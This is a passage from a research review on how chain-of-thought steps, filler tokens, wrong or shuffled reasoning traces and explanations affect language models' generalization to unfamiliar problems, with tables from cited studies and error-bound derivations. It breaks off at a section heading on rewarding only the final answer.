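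The kind of model may account for part of the gap. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts in which two features fitted the labels equally well. In one prompt, for example, the reviews labeled 1 were positive and about movies, and those labeled 0 were negative and about restaurants. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows which feature it picked up. They tried several ways of steering the model toward one feature, including adding a fixed sentence to each example that named the feature, such as a remark that the review ends with an exclamation mark. They called this sentence an explanation, but it came before the label, so it was closer to a very short reasoning trace. The table shows how often two versions of GPT-3 followed the intended feature when it was not the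 obvious one for the data.

| Added to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Labels that hint at the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| A fixed sentence naming the feature | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Examples that fit only that feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction did not help the original GPT-3, while a sentence in every example helped it considerably. Chinchilla was not trained to follow instructions either, which could explain why the instruction helped so little in the odd-one-out game. For the instruction-trained model, a stock sentence naming the feature worked better than examples that showed which feature was intended. However, this model still sorted reviews by sentiment when the intended feature was punctuation, despite instructions and examples to the contrary.

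So naming a feature in the prompt can redirect a model even when the text contains no reasoning about the case at hand. But the people who wrote the prompts for Si and colleagues knew which feature to name. In the odd-one-out game, the model has to use its own experiments to identify the feature that matters in the test, which appears in the examples only as one that earned no reward.

### Keeping a result where later steps can use it

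An explanation may also work as a note. By the last trial, the successful experiment may be three trials back, among descriptions of objects that no longer matter. If the model has already written that unique texture earns the reward, it doesn't have to work this out while comparing three new objects. A reasoning trace that starts by restating the rule serves the same purpose. This would explain why either kind of text was enough to help, and having both would give the model a second chance to record the result correctly.

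Arithmetic provides clearer evidence that models use written steps in this way. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), Zhu, Wang and Sui trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to do long multiplication in written steps. It did about as well when they kept only the numbers and symbols in the steps, and also when they packed each partial result into a single vector that nobody could read. The model relied on the values stored in the steps, and when a value was changed, the later steps usually changed to match. However, long multiplication has far more partial results to track than the odd-one-out game, which has one.

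One could test this role by keeping the explanations in the four examples of Chinchilla's game but preventing the model from writing any in the test game. Most of the benefit should disappear if the explanations work as notes, and most should remain if they work by conveying what kind of game it is. Lampinen and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt, but their comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because whenever the examples included explanations, the test did too.

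### Ruling out other rules

Many rules fit the four example games. Suppose that texture is the missing dimension and that the examples contain no explanations. The rule "If changing the color earned a reward, choose the odd color; otherwise choose the odd shape" fits all four examples but gives the wrong answer in every texture game.

The explanations make this rule much less plausible. Even in a game about shape, the explanation after the third trial rules out texture, which would be pointless if texture could never count. Every example therefore includes texture as a candidate, although it is never the correct dimension. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that explanations placed after answers could help by limiting what a model infers from ambiguous or difficult examples.

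*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extends this idea with prompts that explore an explanation for every possible label instead of only the correct one. This made models more robust on language-understanding data that differed from the examples. The tasks were ordinary text classification, so the result supports the general idea of comparing alternatives but has no direct bearing on causal reasoning.

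Chinchilla did very badly when its examples were the sensible player's games with texture missing. These games contain no texture experiments, and so no lines that present texture as a candidate. The poor result may therefore be evidence that explanations narrow the possibilities. But the model may simply never have tried texture, because in these examples only "color" or "shape" follows the words "into a different". It would then have had no successful experiment to learn from, and even a perfect reasoner could only have reached texture by elimination. Running the three experiments for the model, and leaving it only the last choice, would show which reading is right.

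### A template with one word changed

The least impressive possibility is that Chinchilla copied the wording of the example traces and replaced "shape" with "texture". Those traces differ in only a few words. In each one, a unique *something* earns the reward, one object is the only one of its kind, and the others are alike, so that object is the one to choose.

However, the model has to do more than change a single word to win. It has to take the dimension from the trial that earned a reward, find the feature that occurs only once among the new objects, and choose the object that has it. Still, the examples demonstrate all of these steps for two other dimensions, and a model trained on vast amounts of text already treats color, shape and texture as the same kind of property. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the result partly to strong prior knowledge. A model could fill in every blank correctly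 without representing uniqueness as the cause of the reward.

Two of their results count against the crudest version of this account. With the fourth object, a trace that lists the two alike objects no longer covers the scene, yet Chinchilla still did well. Explanations also helped when the examples contained no trace, so the model could generalize even without a form to fill in for the last choice. Neither result rules out a more flexible form, because a list of two objects can become a list of three, and the explanations have their own stock wording.

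A better control would prevent the model from copying the right answer. The test game could end after two failed experiments, one with color and one with shape. Texture must then be the dimension that counts, but no trial has earned a reward and no explanation has named texture as the answer. The example games could also have two experiments, with texture sometimes among the failures, so that neither the length nor the word would be new. A model could not take its answer from a successful trial, but it could still infer the odd texture by combining the two failures with the fact that one of the three dimensions must count.

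It would also help to replace color, shape and texture with invented properties that have invented names. The model could then learn that the three are alternatives only from the games. Another useful test would be to give Chinchilla explanations that have the usual wording but come from the wrong games. Mismatched explanations didn't help the agents, and nobody knows whether they would have helped Chinchilla.

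The experiment shows that explanatory text can help a model generalize to a dimension that never mattered in its examples, but it doesn't show how the text does this. It also tested only one model, in a very small world with three objects, three useful experiments, rewards that are never random, and a guarantee that exactly one dimension matters.

### Newer models on similar games

Nobody appears to have repeated the missing-dimension test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers would need a harder game, because a current model would almost certainly win the original from a plain description, without any examples. They would also need a model whose reasoning they can turn off, because the important comparison is with a model that writes no reasoning, and the strongest models now always write some.

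The most similar study, *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024), comes from Google DeepMind and shares an author, Jane Wang, with the Chinchilla experiment. Models had to pick up objects to find out which color or shape earned a reward. Without any example games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5 found a rewarding object about as often as a perfect strategy would in the same number of steps. The prompt stated that a single color or shape was responsible, so the models didn't have to discover what kind of rule to look for. It also always asked for thorough reasoning, so there is no comparison with models that weren't asked to reason.

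Their second game, Alchemy, was much harder and is more informative about explanations. The player dips stones into colored potions, which change a stone's size, color or shape and therefore its value. Each potion's effect stays the same for the ten trials of a game and changes in the next game. When the prompt contained the complete record of past trials but no background information about the game, none of the models improved significantly from the first trial to the later ones. Sawyer and colleagues then had each model summarize after every trial what it had learned so far, and replaced the record in the prompt with this summary. With the summaries, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, and only o4-mini did not.

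These summaries resemble Chinchilla's explanations in that the model writes them after the outcome and they contain no facts it lacked before. They can also be wrong. After the first trial of one game, Gemini 2.5 listed large, blue, pointed stones among those worth 1 point. Such stones were worth 15, and the summary after the fifth trial gave the correct value. The benefit is consistent with the summaries serving as notes for later use, but they also made the prompt much shorter, which may itself have helped. Giving the models both the summary and the full record would separate the two effects.

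Worked examples were far less useful in Alchemy. Sawyer and colleagues put up to four opening trials from other games into the prompt, with the observations and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly with one example and no further with more. GPT-4o generally got worse, except with four examples. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that the models could learn only a general way of exploring from the examples, because the potions worked differently in each game. Chinchilla's examples had a similar limitation, since they never showed the right answer for the missing dimension, but their general method was a fixed list of three experiments. Explained examples may help on new problems only when the method they demonstrate is simple enough to copy.

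Card sorting is another task related to the odd-one-out game. The player matches a card to one of four others by a hidden rule, such as color, shape or number, learns only whether each match is right, and has to notice when the rule changes. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model did much worse than people, and accuracy did not rise as a rule stayed in force longer, even though the opening message demonstrated each possible rule. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found that the best of a newer group of models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did as well as people or better when the cards were described in text. The two studies used different models, instructions and scoring, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning traces alone.

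Haznitrama and colleagues also tried giving the models an automatic note at every turn. In card sorting, the note restated the current guess about the rule and the feedback on it. This tended to help, most clearly with the harder cards shown as images, although that gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The notes made no significant difference in a search for tokens hidden in boxes. The researchers point out that the record of moves in the box search already contained what a player needed, whereas a guess about a hidden rule isn't in such a record unless someone writes it down. An explanation after a trial in the odd-one-out game likewise adds information about the rule that the record of moves lacks.

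Writing down a rule can also lower accuracy. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models derive a general rule from a few solved examples before seeing the new question, then apply the rule to answer it. On unfamiliar tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 73.7% with ordinary examples to 61.7% with its own written rule. The small open model Qwen3-4B fell from 53.3% to 38.3%. After training that rewarded it for rules that led to correct answers, Qwen3-4B reached 63.0%, so the earlier drop came from poor rules rather than from the practice of writing them. These models had to answer from the rule instead of the examples, so they lost anything the rule left out. Chinchilla kept the whole record and could use it if an explanation was poor.

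The trained model's rules had separate parts for the regularity, the steps for applying it and the range of cases it covered. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when Wang and colleagues removed the statement of the regularity, and to 2.7% when they removed the steps. That last figure is so far below the model's accuracy with ordinary examples that something more basic probably went wrong, such as answers in an unusable form. Even so, a rule seems to be of little use to these models without directions for applying it, and Chinchilla's example traces always included such directions.

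## Whether the content of the written steps matters

Deleting text changes more than its meaning. When Wang and colleagues removed the steps from their written rules, the rules also became shorter and lost part of their layout, so the drop in accuracy can't show on its own that the missing content was what counted. A fairer test uses a matched control, which is text of about the same length and format whose meaning somebody has removed or made wrong. The share of the gain that survives is

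(score with the control − score with no steps) / (score with real steps − score with no steps)

A share near 1 means that the meaning added little, and a share near 0 means that nearly everything depended on it. For the agents in the wand game the share was about 0, since explanations taken from other situations gave them no benefit. But those agents only had to predict explanations. A language model that writes steps before its answer could benefit in three ways:

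- *Information.* The words work as notes that the model uses later, as in long multiplication.
- *Computation.* Each extra token gives the network another position at which to calculate before it has to answer, whatever the token is.
- *Format.* Steps in the examples or training data show the model what kind of text to write, and the model fills in the content from what it already knows.

### Worked examples with wrong steps

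In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote few-shot examples whose reasoning was on topic but wrong. In one example, the question is how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The proper steps are to add 32 and 42, then subtract 35. The control steps are to calculate that the sister has 10 more than Leah, add 35 to get 45, and subtract an unexplained 6 to reach the right answer, 39.

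They gave these prompts to a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The table shows its scores on GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts.

| Steps in the examples | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Correct | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Wrong but on topic | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Correct, but with the parts in random order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| About something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

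Wang, Min and colleagues report that wrong steps preserve 80–90% of the performance achieved with correct steps. That figure compares total scores, which include what the model achieves without any steps. Wrong steps still preserved most of the gain over that baseline, 73% on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle.

But the model did not imitate the bad reasoning. When it answered correctly, its own steps were almost always sound. It could already do this kind of arithmetic, and the examples mainly prompted it to write the arithmetic out. The result supports the format account of what examples contribute, but leaves open whether the model's own steps could be wrong without doing harm. The usual layout is also not enough by itself, because examples with off-topic steps in that layout led to worse results on GSM8K than examples with no steps.

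Worked examples can also mislead newer models. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), reasoning models often copy steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from an example that shares many words with the new problem.

### Dots in place of steps

A row of dots contains no information about a problem, so any benefit from producing one before an answer can't come from its content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of numbers, the model has to determine whether some three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, a model that answered immediately reached 66%, which is close to guessing, while a model that produced dots first reached 100% with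 a fifth as many passes through the training data.

This is clear evidence for the computation account, but the model learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of its training examples had written steps instead of dots, and those steps were sums of pairs, which can be calculated independently of one another. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. In eight of nine runs, training on written steps that depended on earlier steps did not help either.

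Independence matters because a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes information through a fixed number of layers. Dots add positions side by side but no layers, so they can hold many separate sums but not an arbitrarily long chain in which each result depends on the one before. A written result, by contrast, goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can start from it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as a way to carry the state of a calculation from one pass of the network to the next. On this view, the tokens could carry that state even if their ordinary English meaning were a poor guide to the calculation.

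Pfau and colleagues noted that filler had not helped Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on ordinary test questions. It does help some newer models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between the question and the answer, with no written reasoning. One of their tasks was a short system of equations, such as "x = 51, y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?"

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
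|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Adding two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Adding two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 35% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which would make sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. The effect isn't universal, since a large Qwen model gained slightly on one task and nothing on addition. Brauer and colleagues compared filler with answering immediately, so their figures don't show how much of the gain from real steps comes from computation alone.

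### Steps from the wrong problem

A harsher control is to train a model on steps from another problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) did this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The correct traces came from A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance traveled and estimated distance to the goal. Each trace lists the cells in the order the algorithm handles them, with both distances. For the control, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes but kept each maze's correct path as its answer. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 loop-free mazes. The table gives the percentage of new mazes solved.

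| Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From other mazes | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Models trained on the irrelevant traces kept the whole gain. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, those that learned from irrelevant traces scored 89.1% on new mazes of that kind, compared with 56.2% for those that learned from correct traces. Reinforcement learning then improved both types of model without making their traces reliably more valid. The accuracy of the cave-trained model that had learned from correct traces rose to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

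Swapping a small proportion of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping larger proportions raised it again. The researchers infer that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. Alternatively, a model trained on entirely swapped traces may learn to ignore its trace's content and so avoid repeating its mistakes. A model trained on mostly correct traces would learn to rely on them and become less accurate when they are wrong.

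*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, limits how far the maze result extends. It used iGSM, a program that generates word problems about linked quantities, such as the number of organs in a salt marsh, which depends on how many each manatee there has. The program tracks which quantities each step needs, so it can check a trace exactly. The study trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

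| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here the irrelevant traces preserved none of the gain. Models that wrote them solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven, and they did no better than guessing on problems longer than any in training. The theory of filler predicts this, because the calculations in a long word problem depend on earlier ones. Much of the work in solving a maze might be possible in parallel, as in 3SUM, which could explain why irrelevant traces helped with mazes. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has compared mazes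 and word problems under the same conditions.

The scrambled traces support the conclusion that the steps need to carry the right material but don't have to form a proof that a reader could follow. In the 10% condition, the opening sentences were a jumble of the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact. The model trained on these traces wrote none that passed the check, yet it was as accurate as the model trained on correct traces, even on the longest problems. The model trained only on correct traces also strayed from valid reasoning on longer problems. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. In just over half of these traces, the error was apparent only when the trace was compared with the problem.

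### Training on wrong answers

Developers often train smaller models on reasoning traces from stronger ones, and they usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether discarding them is necessary. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 math problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained several Qwen and Llama models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on one set or the other. On math tests, training on the traces with wrong answers produced 94.7% of the gain from training on those with right answers.

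The models improved even on the training problems, for which they had seen only wrong answers. One model gained 21.5 percentage points from the wrong traces and 23.3 from the right ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches models how to work through a problem, such as by splitting it into parts and keeping a long derivation going. Their conclusion extends the format account from the look of the text to habits of reasoning.

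However, training on traces with wrong answers is a weak test of whether the steps need to be correct. A single arithmetic slip can make the answer wrong, though most of the steps may be sound and relevant. Wrong answers also come more often from hard problems, which might be better training examples and so compensate for the errors.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target, than on competition math. On competition math, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% after training on correct human solutions and up to 23% after training on solutions from a larger model. Even the larger model's solutions with wrong final answers worked better than the human ones. Familiar wording seems to be part of the reason, because human solutions became more useful after a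 model had paraphrased them. On Countdown, where the models scored close to zero before training, those trained on solutions with right answers solved 34–38% and those trained on solutions with wrong answers only 16–21%. Flawed steps may be enough to bring out a skill that a model already has, but much less effective for teaching one it lacks. If so, the content of the steps should matter most on unfamiliar tasks.

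### From puzzle models to large models

Like the wand-game agents, small models trained on one puzzle can show what is possible, but not what usually happens in language models. The maze models show that steps can be useful without being true of the problem. But a maze model learns what its tokens mean only from the maze data, whereas a pretrained model already has uses for words such as "therefore" and would have to learn to disregard them. Even so, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the mazes. Puduppully and colleagues, by contrast, warn against applying their own figures directly to the strongest models.

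Such an inference can fail, as it did with filler. The small models of 2024 needed carefully designed training to benefit from dots, but some large models of 2026 benefit without it. The limit on chains of dependent steps is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the fixed number of layers. But larger models usually have more layers, so they can handle longer chains without writing out steps.

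Larger models also allow a more direct comparison, in which the content of the reasoning changes but its length stays about the same. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing new triples and learning whether each one fitted. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-14B found the rule in 34% of games and wrote about 1,180 tokens per turn. When the prompt asked it to keep track of both the rule and its opposite, it found the rule in 58% of games with about 1,190 tokens per turn, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference. With reasoning turned off, the same request lowered success from 23% to 13%, so the model apparently needed written reasoning to make use of it. But the prompt could also have affected which triples the model tried, so some of the gain may come from better evidence rather than better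 inference.

### Reciting examples and stating rules

If content matters, some kinds of sentence may help more than others with new items. Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose trained model wrote general rules, also examined the model's reasoning traces when it answered directly from examples. They used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the sentences in those traces into four kinds: reciting an example, working directly on the new case, stating a rule, and applying a rule already stated.

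On a selection of unfamiliar tasks, training raised accuracy from 45.2% to 92.4% and shortened the traces by 21%. The number of reciting sentences for every sentence that stated or applied a rule fell from 1.08 to 0.67, a statistically significant drop. Other changes in the same direction could easily be due to chance, including the fall in the overall share of reciting sentences from 16.5% to 12.1% (p = 0.13).

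This fits the idea that rules carry over to new items better than recited examples do, but the evidence is indirect. Training changed the whole model, so the change in the sentences it writes may be a by-product of whatever improved its answers. A matched control would replace the rule sentences with recited examples of equal length, without changing the model.

### Tasks on which reasoning adds nothing or does harm

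People sometimes do worse when they deliberate. Someone who has seen many strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar may recognize a well-formed string by feel, but do worse when asked to explain the pattern. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used such findings to predict where chain-of-thought prompting would fail, and tested models on six types of task where deliberation hurts people. Chain-of-thought prompting sharply reduced performance on three: learning statistical patterns of this kind, recognizing images, and sorting items by a pattern that has exceptions. The parallel with people is therefore only partial, but it helps identify some harmful cases in advance. The result on patterns with exceptions also matters for causal tasks, because a model that writes down a neat rule early can overlook the cases that don't fit.

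Results on commonsense questions are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), longer reasoning helped models understand what a speaker meant, but hurt their performance on some questions about everyday physics and on wording tricks. The study attributes this harm to models sometimes abandoning a correct first answer as they reasoned further. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was correlated with failure on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them. The correlation alone would not show this, because hard questions could cause both long traces and mistakes.

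Written steps also can't supply a fact the model lacks. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They ran nine reasoning models at low, medium and high effort where the model allowed it, and found no significant trend in accuracy as effort increased. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 90%. The ranges contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, and more effort did not reliably improve this.

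GPT-5.2 improved much more than the average, with its median error falling from 70.6% at low effort to 37.3% at high effort. However, GPT-4.1 had an error of 38.7% without writing a reasoning trace. Some apparent losses are misleading. Gemini 3 Pro's error rose from 15.9% to 20.9% with more effort, but at low effort it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions, and those it did answer tended to be easier.

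## When step-by-step reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems

Written steps can connect facts that a model learned separately, but they can't supply a fact it never learned. For example, an encyclopedia's page about France might name the capital without describing its weather, while its page about Paris does. A model trained on both pages may never have seen "France's capital" near "oceanic climate". If someone asks about the climate of France's capital, the model can still write that the capital is Paris and then give the climate described on the page about Paris.

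Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to explain why reasoning can help even though it adds no new data. They argue that experience is local, meaning that a document or a moment in a person's life usually covers a few closely related things. If these clusters overlap, reasoning steps can lead from one to the next.

### Two variables never seen together

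Take three yes-or-no variables in a chain, A → B → C. The training data contain many records of A with B and many of B with C, but none of A with C. From these records a model can learn that P(B | A) = 0.8, P(C | B) = 0.9 and P(C | not B) = 0.2. It can then work out a probability that it never had the data to learn directly:

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

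The sum assumes that once B is known, knowing A doesn't help predict C. If A affected C by a second route, the records of B with C would mix cases with and without A, and 0.76 could be wrong.

A reasoning trace usually states one value of B rather than a probability. In 80% of traces, the model would write that B occurred and then give C a 90% chance. In the other 20%, it would write that B did not occur and give C a 20% chance. The average over many traces is 76%, although no single trace gives that figure.

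Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for chains like this one, reasoning through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering directly. Their proof considers a learner whose training rewards accuracy but also pulls every probability toward 0.5. When two variables never occur together, the learner has no data to counter this pull, so its direct estimate of P(C | A) is 0.5. For neighboring variables, the data keep the estimates closer to their true values. If the pull moved each of the three learned probabilities a tenth of the way toward 0.5, they would become 0.77, 0.86 and 0.23, and the sum would give about 0.72, which is much closer to the truth than 0.5.

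To test whether real networks behave this way, Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on ten invented systems of 100 yes-or-no variables each. Each training record listed the values of one variable and its neighbors in the graph, with some missing at random. For 25 selected pairs of variables, no record included both variables in the pair. At test, the model was given the value of one variable from such a pair and had to output the probability of the other's value.

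The model's estimates were significantly more accurate when it first generated other variables and their values, and about as accurate as when the researchers chose the ideal intermediate variables for it. Generating the same number of irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps rather than from the extra computation that filler text such as rows of dots can provide.

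The benefit of reasoning steps also depended on the training data. When the records grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model learned no reliable links and based its answers on how common each value was overall. When the records included nearly every variable, steps added little. Steps were also unnecessary for pairs of variables that had occurred together in the local records, because the model's direct answers were already almost perfect. A model that answered directly needed over three times as much training to match the one that combined local records with steps, even though the direct model's records contained the test pairs.

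The researchers built systems with strong links because the effects of links multiply along a chain of yes-or-no variables. If each variable changes the probability of the next by 0.7, the first changes the probability of the sixth by only 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. With weaker links, the first variable would have almost no effect on the sixth, and a model that ignored the evidence would look nearly as accurate as one that reasoned well.

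These probabilities all concern observations rather than interventions, a distinction that matters for causal tasks. The same assumption holds in the barometer example, since the needle adds nothing about the storm for someone who already knows the pressure. A model that had never seen readings and storms together could reason through the pressure and correctly infer a 75% chance of a storm. But if someone had set the needle by hand, the same steps would still give 75%, when the right answer is 19%. The mistake would be inferring the pressure from the needle, because a needle set by hand is not evidence of the pressure. Chaining familiar associations can therefore help a model relate variables it has never seen together without making it any better at causal questions.

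### One hard question as several easy ones

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, describe the advantage of steps in a way that isn't tied to probabilities. Suppose a model has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by 10, and add. It has never seen a problem like 7 × 26, but it can answer four familiar questions instead:

- 7 × 2 = 14
- 10 × 14 = 140
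- 7 × 6 = 42
- 140 + 42 = 182

The drawback is that each question may depend on earlier answers. If the model gets 7 × 2 wrong, it will go on to answer the wrong questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the total error by the sum of two parts. One is the error the model would make on the last question if everything before it had gone right. The other is the extra error from the model's own earlier answers leading it to a different last question.

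This extra error can be as large as the measure of error allows, even for a model whose every answer is nearly right, if a tiny difference can tip a later step. Otherwise its growth depends on two numbers. The model's answer changes by at most φ for each unit of change in the question, and the next question changes by at most δ for each unit of change in the earlier questions and answers. When δ = 1 and there are K steps, the errors can grow by a factor of

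1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(K−2)

For ten steps, this factor is about 2 if φ = 0.5, 9 if φ = 1, and 511 if φ = 2. Errors can level off, accumulate steadily or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive the model is to small changes in its input.

The analysis assumes the problem has already been broken into easier questions. Schoolbooks provide this breakdown for multiplication, but in a causal investigation, deciding what to ask next is often most of the work. A model may have learned every step it needs but be unable to choose which to take first.

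### Bounding the error of a new combination

A language model writes discrete tokens, so a slight error in its probabilities disappears as long as the right token remains the most probable. Liang, Yuan and Zhou use this fact in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* to bound the error on a new combination of steps. The training data show only single steps, never a whole chain or a question paired with its final answer. Their first theorem states that

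R(F) ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The symbols have the following meanings, with natural logarithms throughout:

- T is the number of steps, the last of which gives the answer, and k is the number of tokens in each step.
- Rᵢ is the model's average loss on step i when everything before that step is correct. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a step is the average over its k tokens.
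- F is the whole procedure, in which the model works from its own earlier steps. R(F) is its average loss on the final answer.
- B is the largest loss that a token can have. Any probability below a small threshold ε counts as ε, so B = log(1/ε).

Suppose ε is 0.01, each step is one token long, and the average loss on each of ten steps is 0.001. Then B is log 100, or about 4.61, and the bound is (4.61 / 0.693) × 0.01, or about 0.066.

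That figure is a loss, but the proof also limits the error rate. The model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss was at least log 2, or 0.693. A step with an average loss of 0.001 can therefore go wrong in at most 0.001 / 0.693 of cases, or 0.14%. Until the first mistake, the model's text is identical to the correct text, so its losses on correct text apply. At least one of the ten steps goes wrong in at most 1.4% of cases, and the final answer can't be wrong more often than that. The theorem assumes nothing about what happens after a mistake and counts the maximum loss.

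The bound grows with the number of steps. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so no general argument from single-step losses can avoid this growth. The bound also gets weaker as the steps get longer. With 20 tokens per step and the same losses, it would be 1.3 instead of 0.066.

A second result describes how the error from limited training data grows with the length of the chain. Because one model handles every step, it can learn from all the examples together. With T steps and n examples per step, this error grows in proportion to √(T/n), so quadrupling the chain's length doubles the error. This assumes that the range of functions the model can represent doesn't grow too much as it takes on more kinds of step.

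The most important condition is that the steps in the new chain resemble the steps in training. If they don't, the bound has an extra term for the mismatch at every step, and this term can easily outweigh the rest.

### Longer chains of familiar operations

Liang and colleagues tested their account on Atom-Task, in which a model must apply a list of operations to a string of symbols. The five possible operations include reversing the string and removing duplicates. They trained Qwen3-4B on chains of one operation, of three, or of three and five, with about 5,000 single steps in each training set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new chains.

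| Operations per training chain | 3 at test | 5 at test | 7 at test | 9 at test | 9 at test, no written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| Three | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 | 5.1 |
| Three or five | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 5.7 |

Written steps greatly improved accuracy on longer chains. Another experiment restricted one operation at a time to single-step training examples. Models trained with written steps could still use that operation in chains of nine, with accuracy ranging from 66.7% (for duplicating the string) to 87.1% (for reversing it). Models trained without written steps scored 3.4% and 5.5% on the same two tests.

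The top row matches the theorem most closely, because those models were trained only on single steps, but it also has the weakest results. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, a model that is right on 91.8% of three-operation chains would be right on about 77% of nine-operation chains, but the actual figure was 22.3%. Steps must have been harder in long chains than in short ones, presumably because training had not included such long lists of operations or some of the strings they produce. Adding a modest number of three-operation chains to the training data removed most of this difficulty, even though the total number of steps in the data stayed the same.

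Each step in these traces restated the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on chains of three operations, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on chains of seven. The question still listed the operations, so the model could in principle have worked out which step it had reached, but it did so less reliably as the chain grew. The record serves the same purpose as Chinchilla's notes about which feature had earned a reward.

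### Rewarding only the final answer

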